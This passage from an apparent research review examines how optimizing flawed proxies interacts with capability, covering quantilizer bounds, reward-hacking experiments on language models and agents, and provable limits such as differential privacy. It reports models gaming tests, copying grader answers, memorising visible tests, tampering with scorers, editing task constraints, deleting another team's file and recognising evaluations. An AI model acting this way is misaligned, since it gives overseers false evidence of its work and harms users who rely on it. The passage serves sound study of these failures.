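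|---|---|
| KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats | about 13% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 9 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| No action more than 10 times as likely | 1 in 100 million |

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy reward and the true reward have a positive correlation r under the baseline. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

where the gains are improvements over the baseline, in standard deviations of each reward. If r is 0.9 and χ² is 9, any policy whose proxy gain exceeds about 1.3 standard deviations must also improve the true reward, however it was found. They also show that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can give such a guarantee.

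The correlation r is hard to estimate. If the baseline causes a disaster once in a billion decisions, a sample will almost certainly contain none, so the estimate may be much too high. The bound also applies only to the total true reward, so a policy could satisfy it while making one particular harm worse.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five settings. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better:

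| Setting | Baseline | No limit | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood sugar control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

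Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without a limit. The chi-squared penalty did best in every row, and its advantage was large in blood sugar control, where the KL penalty did not improve on the baseline. In the chatbot test, the two penalties differed by less than the variation between training runs, and the test used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The results also use the best strength found for each penalty, which would be harder for designers to choose without seeing the true reward.

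### What distance leaves out

Distance from a baseline is only a rough guide to danger. Wahi gives a bound that applies to any optimizer. If the proxy's error always lies within a range of width M, moving a KL distance d from the baseline changes the average error by at most M·√(d/2). At 0.15 nats, this limit is just over a quarter of M. That may be acceptable when the possible errors are small, but it gives little assurance when they include a disaster.

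Wahi also shows that a policy further from the baseline can exploit the proxy less, because the distance doesn't measure whether the policy has moved towards the proxy's mistakes. In one example, the baseline is equally likely to give any of three answers, all worthless, and the proxy wrongly gives the second a score of 1. A policy that mostly gives the first answer is 0.28 nats from the baseline and has an average error of 0.15. A policy that gives the second answer 40% of the time is only 0.013 nats away but has an average error of 0.4.

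Another way to limit movement is to stop training early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) simulated small decision problems and optimized a proxy for the true reward increasingly hard. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. They also derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall.

All of these limits can also block improvements. In the pandemic simulation, a policy trained directly on the true reward scored −2.65, far above any policy that stayed near the baseline. The parcel company faces the same trade-off with Route D, in which staff sort the parcels before loading. If the dispatchers would think of Route D once in a billion schedules, a 0.1-quantilizer will choose it at most once in a hundred million. A cap loose enough to give Route D a 1% chance would also allow a 1% chance of an equally rare disaster.

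## What experiments show about capability and gaming

In theory, a more capable optimizer that stays within a limit may do more harm than a weaker one, the same amount, or less. Experiments can show what happens in practice, but "more capable" covers several changes that researchers often make together. A model may be larger, be better at most tasks, have trained for longer on a flawed measure, make more attempts before it submits an answer, or take on longer tasks. Each change can affect gaming differently.

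### Small networks trained from scratch

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They defined nine flawed proxy rewards, each paired with a true reward that the agents never received. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation.

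For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and for four of those it fell suddenly at a certain size. In one traffic simulation, the true aim was short journeys and the proxy was average speed. Small networks let the cars they controlled join a motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped those cars on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the stopped cars' delays also raised the average journey time.

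Average speed would have looked like a safe proxy in tests of the smaller networks. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by measuring how much their actions differed from those of a trusted smaller network, which is similar to limiting distance from a baseline. Every detector they tried scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

The other four proxies caused no such fall. One of them rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points, which was the true aim. (A few agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.)

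Larger networks and longer training could also have different effects under the same proxy. With another Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth flying, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training did, after an initial period in which both rewards rose. In the traffic simulation, letting the agent control its cars more precisely lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. It is hard to call this exploitation, because the proxy rewarded the two policies almost equally and so gave the agent no reason to prefer the better one.

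The count of five depends partly on how one defines the true reward. In the blood sugar simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerous lows but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they defined the true reward as the patient's expected costs, but a patient with good insurance might consider it a success.

These networks learned from reward alone and had no other information about roads or patients. A language model's training data includes text about both, so it might infer what its designers wanted.

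### Larger language models with the same training

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained language models to solve programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object programmed to compare as equal to anything, so it matched the right answer in every test. The researchers counted a solution as gamed if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests but less than 10% of a complete suite.

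They gave models of different sizes from the Qwen2.5 family the same tasks, reward and amount of training. They also showed each trained model some gamed solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and why:

| Model size (parameters) | Solutions gamed after training | Gamed solutions the model could fully explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8% | 10% |
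| 7 billion | 48% | 62% |
| 14 billion | 65% | 78% |

Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold in scale. Three model sizes are too few to locate a threshold precisely, but the smallest model gamed far less often than the next. It may have lacked the skill to find the loopholes. Models of seven or eight billion parameters from two other families gamed about as often as the Qwen model of similar size, so the result is not specific to Qwen.

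Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found a different pattern. They used text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017. In some of these games, the agent receives a visible score while researchers keep a hidden score that measures what they want. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible score. After training, all four showed a gap between the two scores. Before training, they had done badly and shown no comparable gap.

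In the game Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps, but it earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. Models of every size learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At both 7 and 14 billion parameters, the visible score ended near 22 and the hidden score near zero. A much larger model that did complete laps, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, had a visible score of 24 and a hidden score of 48. Stepping back and forth therefore earned nearly as high a visible score as completing laps, and it was much easier to find.

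In another game, Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut, but it loses visible points for doing so only when a supervisor is present. In the two more successful runs at seven billion parameters, the hidden score was about 10 and the visible score about 25. At 14 billion parameters, the hidden score was about 25 and the visible score about 40. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap between the scores as narrowing, though on these rounded figures it stays at about 15. The larger model did better by the designers' standard but still took the shortcut. The 14-billion-parameter runs of both games stopped before training had settled, so their scores might have changed with more training.

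The two studies' results may differ because one loophole was easier to exploit than the other. Even the smallest model could find the loop in Boat Race, so larger models had no advantage. Exploiting the flawed test suite required some knowledge of programming, which a larger model was more likely to have.

### More training, and different training

In the programming experiment, the results depended on how long Beigi and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model. The share of complete tests it passed rose to 49% at around step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the share of flawed tests it passed rose to 86%. Gaming did not become frequent until around step 164, so anyone who had stopped training at step 100 would have had good reason to think that the flawed tests worked.

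The researchers then copied the model at around step 180 and continued training under different rewards. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model moved to the one still open, which accounted for 85–91% of its gaming. This is a controlled example of what Yudkowsky calls the nearest unblocked strategy. Rewarding the model on the complete tests cut gaming from 40% to 3%. But when the researchers later restored the flawed tests, gaming became frequent again within 22 steps. The model could explain the loopholes throughout, so better tests had stopped it from using them but hadn't erased what it had learned about them.

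The kind of training also matters. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as searching logs or speeding up a program, that they could solve honestly or by a shortcut. One log-search task takes about eight steps to do honestly, but in one run OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the grader's answers and copied them in two steps. The benchmark detects gaming from the record of each model's actions rather than inferring it from a wrong answer.

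| Model | Tasks solved | Gamed, standard tasks | Gamed, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and the same initial training on text. After that, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The 95% confidence interval for the gaming rate is 0.1–2.6% for V3 and 10.0–18.5% for R1-Zero. The two models are the same size, so size cannot explain the difference.

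Thaman calls the comparison between R1-Zero and V3 observational because the two models differ in everything that happened after the initial training. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to game, or V3 may have learned from its examples to behave like a conscientious assistant. o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved almost the same share of tasks, but o3 gamed in nearly 12% of standard cases and Claude in none, which suggests that training can matter more than ability.

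Thaman made the harder tasks require more honest work but left the shortcuts unchanged. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models gamed more, including the two that had never gamed on the standard tasks. Thaman concludes that models take a shortcut when honest work becomes hard enough by comparison. If so, a more capable model should game less on any given task, because it finds the honest work easier. But people tend to give more capable models harder tasks.

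### More search and longer tasks

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied agents that write whole programs, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each of the 30 tasks comes with a written specification and two sets of tests. Visible tests check one feature at a time, and hidden tests check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The researchers define the gaming gap as

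Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of running a search in which an outer program repeatedly asks the agent to improve its code. More steps did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and the worst gaps often grew. In one run, the search produced a real C compiler, 7,900 lines long, that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It then found a program that recognised the visible test inputs and looked up the expected outputs in a stored table. The search selected this program, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, whereas a shorter search would have returned the compiler.

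When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task.

Longer tasks had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Length predicts the gap only roughly, explaining about a fifth of the variation.

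Longer programs also had fewer tests per line of code. The short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines, or about ten per thousand lines, while the long ones averaged 54 for 45,600 lines, or just over one per thousand. The effect of length may therefore be partly an effect of sparse testing. Either way, anyone setting a limit faces the problem that a fixed number of checks covers less of the system's behaviour as its work grows.

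Thaman also found more gaming when models had to complete several tasks in sequence. Some increase is almost inevitable, because a longer sequence offers more opportunities. If a model gamed 2% of steps independently, it would game at least once in about 10% of five-step sequences. However, the rate jumped at the fifth step and then levelled off, whereas more opportunities alone would have raised it steadily. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the model can't see, so the model can no longer confirm that its honest work will pass.

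### Comparing finished models

Zhao and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps. Nearly all the models passed most of the visible tests, so differences between models appeared only in the hidden ones. A strong model could still have a large gap. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search methods.

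The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. It reports how often agents from 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a file that another team was still using.

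| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest public models cheated least, which is good evidence against the simple claim that gaming rises with general capability. But the intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the ranking among the best models is unreliable.

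The tracker can't show that capability caused the low rates, because its models come from companies that use different data, training methods and safety measures. A company with the resources to build a stronger model may also do more to train cheating out of it. The dialect studies that compared finished models of different sizes had the same weakness. Estimating the effect of capability would require models that differ in little else. Low rates may also partly reflect models recognising the tests, as Apollo found GPT-6 Astra often did.

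How often a model cheats also depends heavily on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Of the agents that saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A low rate of cheating in one situation may therefore not hold in another.

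Reviews of the wider literature find similar problems. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, concludes that differences in test methods, judges and numbers of attempts make models hard to compare, and that the relation between capability and safety remains poorly understood. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence on reward hacking as "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the size of the risk, and the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

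### Inability that looks like gaming

A system may fail a hidden test because it gamed the visible ones or because it couldn't do the job. SpecBench's gap between visible and hidden test results includes both kinds of failure. In one database, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts did not share the information they needed to work together. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this was not deliberate gaming, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Stronger models tend to have smaller gaps, but much of that trend may be due to their being better programmers.

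The broken database is equally useless to the user in either case. But failures due to inability should become rarer as models improve, while a better model may be just as likely to exploit a loophole that earns a high reward.

A high score can also be misleading. In one gridworld, a tile may switch the agent off, and the hidden score rewards agents that don't avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. The result therefore wasn't evidence that the model would accept being switched off in general.

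Some apparent gaming may come from unclear instructions. Çağatan and Zhao did not tell models the aim of each game. When they told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. This was still less than half the score of the Thinking version, which had worked out the aim itself.

### Better understanding and more routes

This evidence shows both expected effects of capability. A stronger model is more likely to identify what its designers wanted and to be able to do it, as when Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without being asked. A stronger optimizer also has more ways to satisfy the measure without doing the job, as when the larger networks in the traffic experiment stopped the cars or the longer search found the lookup table.

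Greater capability seems to increase gaming when it makes the loophole easier to reach, and to reduce gaming when it makes the honest solution easier to reach. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the loopholes took some skill to find and training rewarded models for using them, so larger models gamed more. In SpecBench, the agents received no further training on the flawed tests, and most of the difficulty lay in writing a good program, so stronger models did better. This explanation fits the main results, but these experiments were not designed to test it.

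Gaming could also fall on every fixed benchmark without falling in use, because developers may give better models larger tasks. If they move from 5,000-line programs to 50,000-line ones, SpecBench's trend would add about 27 points to the worst gaps. The models' improvement might offset that increase, but Zhao and colleagues did not estimate the two effects together. Rates of gaming also don't measure severity, and a more capable agent might do more damage each time it cheats.

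### Flawed objectives and limits

Most of these experiments gave a system a flawed objective and no separate limit. Because every improvement in an objective's measure earns more reward, the system always has an incentive to distort that measure. A limit creates this incentive only until the measure is within bounds. If the parcel company's vans already average 1.5 minutes of speeding per shift, the planning program gains nothing by reducing the recorded figure to one minute. Experiments on objectives may therefore exaggerate how much a system would distort a measure when it can easily meet the limit.

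Experiments with only one score may also miss what makes a limit fail, because they can't measure how strongly a separate reward would push the system towards a route that the score doesn't measure.

The closest evidence on limits is Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto's safety-filter experiment, in which more search could make the answers more or less safe, depending on the reward model. Thaman saw o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero try to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially on harder tasks. This is more direct than finding a way around a constraint, and a limit offers little protection if the system can edit it.

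### What a direct test would vary

A direct test would give a system an objective and a separate limit, and measure the actual harm in a way that plays no part in training. Researchers would then change one kind of capability at a time:

| Change | Keep the same |
|---|---|
| Model size | Model family, training data, training method and amount of training |
| Amount of training | Model, tasks, objective and limit |
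| Number of attempts | Trained model and the rule for choosing among attempts |
| Length of task | Model and number of checks per unit of work |

The main result would be how much harm occurs while the system stays within the limit, and how this changes as capability increases. Each system should also be run without the limit to show how much harm the limit prevents.

To tell gaming from inability, researchers could run every task in two versions, one with an unmeasured route and one without. For the parcel company's program, one version would let it cut rest breaks and the other would not. If drivers have more accidents only when the program can cut breaks, it is using that route. If they have just as many accidents in both versions, the program is probably bad at making safe schedules.

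*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers a way to build part of such a test. The benchmark plants loopholes in ordinary computing tasks so that software can detect automatically when an agent uses one. It therefore doesn't rely on human inspectors or other language models, which can misjudge what an agent did. But researchers already know about the loopholes they plant, and a more capable system might find others, so the test would still need an independent measure of harm.

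Researchers would need about 2,300 runs of each model to distinguish reliably between a gaming rate of 1% and one of 2%. At the $5 to $50 per run that Thaman reports for leading models, that would cost roughly $12,000 to $115,000 for every model and setting.

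## Constraints that hold whatever the optimizer's skill

Even after thousands of runs with one model, researchers can't be sure how its successor will behave. But a few limits have proofs that apply to both models.

Let s(π) be the measured statistic under policy π, and h(π) the harm. A limit on s protects against any optimizer if

h(π) ≤ φ(s(π)) for every policy π that the optimizer could reach

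where φ is a known function that never falls as s rises. Keeping s at or below d then keeps the harm at or below φ(d). The optimizer's objective and its method of search appear nowhere in the argument, so improving them makes no difference.

Suppose the parcel company wants nobody to drive for more than nine hours a day, and its trackers record how long each van's engine runs. Nobody can drive with the engine off, so if each driver keeps the same van all day, hours at the wheel can't exceed engine hours. Capping each van at nine engine hours then enforces the limit however capable the planning program is. The company loses some deliveries because engines also idle in traffic and at the kerb, but engine hours can only overstate driving time.

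If the program can move drivers between vans, it can have someone drive one van for nine hours and another for five while keeping both engines within the cap. The company can fix the limit by adding up engine hours for each driver instead of each van.

The original limit was sound for every schedule that the program's actions allowed, so a longer search or better forecasts would not have broken it. It broke because the program gained a new action. Wahi proves a simple version of this point. If one set of policies contains another, the worst gap between proxy and true reward is at least as big in the larger set. A guarantee about every reachable policy therefore needs a fresh check whenever a system gains a new tool or permission.

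### Small errors on every policy

Many proxies err in both directions. Suppose a measure R̂ and the true value R differ by at most ε on every policy. Let π̂ be the policy that scores best on the measure and π* the one that is truly best. Then

R(π̂) ≥ R̂(π̂) − ε ≥ R̂(π*) − ε ≥ R(π*) − 2ε

The middle step holds because π̂ scores at least as well as π* on the measure. Optimizing the measure, however hard, therefore loses at most 2ε compared with optimizing the true objective. If the company's estimate of useful deliveries is never wrong by more than three parcels per shift, a schedule that maximizes the estimate falls short of the best schedule by at most six. For a limit on harm, the error counts only once, so if measured harm is at most d, actual harm is at most d + ε.

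The bound is looser for long tasks. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a version for an agent that takes H steps, where the reward for each step is wrong by at most ε. The loss is then at most 2Hε. With an error of 0.01 per step, the loss could reach 0.8 over 40 steps and 20 over 1,000.

The words "every policy" are essential. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an introduction to the mathematics of learning from samples, gives an example of what goes wrong without them. Each case is a number between 0 and 1, and the right label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 otherwise. One possible classifier memorises the labels of the training cases and answers +1 to everything else. It makes no errors on the sample but is wrong on half of all new cases. An optimizer that scores classifiers only by their error on the sample would rate this one as highly as one that had learned the rule.

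A large sample makes the measured error of a classifier accurate, provided somebody chose the classifier before looking at the sample. If the optimizer picks the classifier afterwards, the measured error has to be accurate for all the candidates at once. For 95% confidence that measured and true error rates differ by at most five percentage points, the standard bound requires about 740 cases for a single classifier and only about 3,500 for all of a million classifiers. But if the optimizer may choose from every possible classifier, no sample is large enough, because some classifiers memorise the sample and still get other cases wrong.

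A larger sample doesn't correct a faulty measure, though. If a sensor can't detect dirt under a rug, all 3,500 readings will miss it. To bound that kind of error, someone has to know how the sensor can fail.

### A robot that hides dirt

A designer can calculate a proxy's error exactly if the world is small enough. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulates a room of 25 squares with four pieces of dirt and a bin. A robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one piece at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy is a cheap sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, including covered ones. The true reward counts only pieces delivered to the bin.

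Two things raise the sensor score without a delivery: covering dirt, and picking it up but still holding it when time runs out. Osei charges a cost of 1 for each. The possible outcomes for a piece of dirt are then:

| Outcome | Gain in sensor score | Deliveries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covered with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Still in the robot at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
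| Left alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row the first number is the sum of the other two, so for the whole room

gain in sensor score = deliveries + cost

This identity follows from the rules of the room and holds for every policy. If the designer can keep the cost at or below K in every run, then

deliveries ≥ gain in sensor score − K

If K is zero, a robot that has raised the sensor score by four must have delivered all four pieces. A robot that does nothing also satisfies the limit, so the limit rules out faked cleaning, but the objective still has to give the robot a reason to clean.

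The identity also makes penalties effective. In the earlier table of delivery routes, no penalty could steer the program away from skipping rest breaks, because the measured harm of skipping them was zero. Here each faked piece adds 1 to the score and 1 to the measured harm, so any penalty weight above 1 should make faking worse than leaving the dirt alone.

Osei first trained a small neural network on the sensor alone. It scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor, covered two pieces and delivered none. A second network, trained with a penalty weight of 2, got the same sensor score but covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces.

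That improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because the second network also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from recorded examples of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote those examples, and the robot slid back towards its old behaviour. The experiment also used a single room layout and did not test a hard cap.

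The reported figures contain some slips. Osei writes that the second robot abandoned no dirt, but its recorded cost of 1, with no covering, means it finished the run still holding a piece. It may have kept the piece because training discounted later costs by 5% per step, so a penalty of 2 that came 14 or more steps after a pickup weighed less than the point the pickup earned. The first robot's sensor score rose from 20 to 23, but the accounts list a gain of 2. The identity doesn't depend on these numbers, but they are weak evidence for it.

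Now suppose an update lets the robot push dirt under a cupboard, out of the sensor's sight. Each piece adds 1 to the sensor score and nothing to deliveries or cost. With K at zero, the robot can hide all four pieces, and the old bound promises four deliveries when there have been none. If u is the number of pieces hidden in ways that the cost doesn't count, the correct identity is

gain in sensor score = deliveries + cost + u

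and nobody is measuring u. The identity was never false for the original room. It stopped applying because the robot could do something new.

The cost is weak because it lists particular ways to cheat. Osei could instead define the cost as the number of pieces that disappear from the sensor's view without reaching the bin, which would cover the cupboard and any later trick. But that requires a reliable count at the bin, which Osei assumes is unavailable in training. A designer who had one could reward deliveries directly. Osei also acknowledges that the identity needs every piece of dirt to have exactly one outcome, and that a messier environment would need a different argument.

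### Anonymous tables

People who publish data about individuals have faced much the same problem for decades. In their case the optimizer is an attacker who searches the data for facts about particular people.

In the mid-1990s, a Massachusetts agency released the health records of state employees without names or addresses. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) describes how Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, found the governor's record in 1997 using a $20 list of Cambridge voters. Six people on the list had the governor's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postcode.

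Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati proposed a remedy, *k-anonymity*, which requires each record in a published table to match at least k − 1 others on all attributes an outsider might already know, such as age and postcode. Publishers achieve this by making the attributes vaguer, for example giving an age as "under 30". Anyone can check the condition by counting rows.

But a table can satisfy the condition and still reveal private information. If all four people in a group have the same illness, an attacker can learn a member's illness without knowing which record is theirs. The risk is greater when tables can be combined. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, imagine two hospitals that each publish an anonymized table. Alice's employer knows her age and postcode, and that she has been to both. Her details match four records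 in one table and six in the other, but AIDS is the only condition that appears in both groups, so her employer can infer that she has it.

To see how often this would work, Ganta and colleagues took two sets of census records. From each set they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common, and anonymized the samples separately with k set to 5. Comparing the two anonymized tables revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one set and about 60% in the other. The limit did not protect these people, even though every table met it. Ganta and colleagues note that these methods were not designed for cases where several organisations publish independently.

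An attacker doesn't always need outside information, either. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Anonymizing Clinical Data* (2025) describes an attack on tables in which a range, such as 30 to 40, replaces an exact number. Using only the table, the attack can identify many values in a range as implausible, so the range protects a person's privacy less than it appears to.

K-anonymity is a condition on the table alone, but the harm also depends on what else an attacker knows or can compute. Counting matching rows cannot account for a table that another hospital will publish next year.

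### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of *differential privacy*, argues that the famous failures came from inadequate goals and not from faulty implementation. Differential privacy puts its condition on the process that produces the release. As Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, defines it, a randomized process M satisfies it if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

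Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here ε is the privacy loss the publisher will accept and is unrelated to the error bound above. When ε is small, every output is almost as likely without your record as with it.

An old survey technique satisfies this definition. Each person privately flips a coin and answers a sensitive question truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes therefore says yes three times in four, and anyone else says it one time in four. Since no answer is more than three times as likely for one person as for another, ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. The researcher can still estimate the true share of the group, which is probably about 30% if 40% of people say yes.

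The steps that gave the quantilizer's bound also work here, with the database that lacks your record in place of the trusted baseline. For any harm that follows from an output and is never negative,

expected harm with your record ≤ e^ε · expected harm without it

Suppose an insurer consults the published results and would have a 10% chance of refusing you if your record were left out. With ε at 0.1, including your record can raise that chance to at most about 11%, even if nobody foresaw that an insurer would use the results.

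Attackers gain nothing by being clever with the output. The proof, which appears in the lecture notes *Lecture 3*, takes a few lines. Let f be any computation on the release, and let S be any set of results that f might produce. Let T be the set of releases that f would turn into a result in S. Then

Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] = e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ S]

The middle inequality is the definition applied to T. The definition covers every set of outputs, including whichever one the attacker's method picks out. Fioretto and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds against unlimited computing power, new outside information and attacks that nobody has invented yet.

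The ratio in the definition matters, as it did for limits on distance from a baseline. Ganta and colleagues note that the guarantee fails completely if the definition limits total variation distance instead. A publisher who released one random person's full record from a database of a million would expose somebody every time, but would still pass a very strict limit of that kind, because changing any one person's record affects the output only one time in a million.

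The protection weakens with use. Privacy losses from separate releases add up, so 100 answers with ε at 0.1 can bring the total to 10. The inequality still holds at that level, but it gives little protection because an output may be 22,000 times as likely with your record as without it. Dwork accepts that accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy, and calls the choice of ε "a social question".

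Other harms fall outside the definition of differential privacy. Dwork gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen whether or not she took part, so the increase doesn't count as a loss of privacy under the definition. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, from the US standards agency NIST, also lists practical hazards: a badly chosen ε, faulty code, bias in the results, and an intruder who steals the original data from the server.

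As that last hazard shows, an AI developer would have to copy the proof's setting, in which the attacker sees only the output of a process that somebody else controls. The proof doesn't cover an optimizer that can read the raw records or edit the code that adds the noise. Differential privacy is also harder to check than k-anonymity. Anyone can count the rows in a k-anonymous table, but an auditor can't tell from a single release whether the process behind it was differentially private, and so has to examine the process.

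### Passing every test of a certain kind

A guarantee that a system will pass every test in a stated class is stronger than a handful of checks but weaker than a proof about everything. Multicalibration, mentioned earlier with the fairness limits, is one such guarantee. It requires that, within every group in a chosen collection, an outcome happens to about 30% of the members whose predicted chance of it is 30%, and likewise for every other prediction.

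Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, generalised the idea. Imagine a medical board that is auditing a program's predictions of five-year survival. The board receives patient files with outcomes attached. Either the outcomes are what really happened, or somebody drew them at random using the program's predicted probabilities. The program passes if, for every test A in the class,

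|Pr[A answers yes on real outcomes] − Pr[A answers yes on simulated outcomes]| ≤ ε

Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access for the board. At the first, it sees only patients' files and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the program's predictions for those patients. At the third, it can query the program about any patient, and at the fourth, it can also read the program's code. They prove that passing at the second level is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. At the first two levels, a program can pass if its size is roughly proportional to that of the tests. At the upper two, under plausible assumptions about computation, it sometimes has to be far larger. They take this as a scientific reason to let auditors query an algorithm directly instead of giving them only its past predictions.

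A clever optimizer can exploit whatever the class of tests leaves out. Suppose half of all possible delivery rounds are certain to end in an accident and the other half are certain not to, but no test in the class can distinguish the two halves. A model that predicts a 50% chance of an accident for every round then passes every test, although it is wrong about each one. Dwork and colleagues use the same example in abstract form. If the dangerous rounds pay better, a planning program that can identify them will choose only those, so the real accident rate will be 100% while the model still predicts 50%.

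The promise does hold against less capable optimizers, in a way that designers can calculate. Consider a test that answers yes when a round belongs to some group and ended in an accident. Passing it means that

(share of rounds in the group) × |actual accident rate − average prediction| ≤ ε

If the tests cover the group of rounds that a planning program picks, the predictions are about right for those rounds, however hard the program searches for errors. With ε at 0.01, if the program picks a fifth of all rounds, the accident rate in those rounds can be at most five percentage points above the prediction. If it picks only the best 1%, the error could be as large as 100 points, so the guarantee is no longer useful. The designers can enlarge the class of tests to match a stronger optimizer, but they have to do so before it starts choosing, and they need data on the kinds of rounds it will choose.

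### Taking actions away

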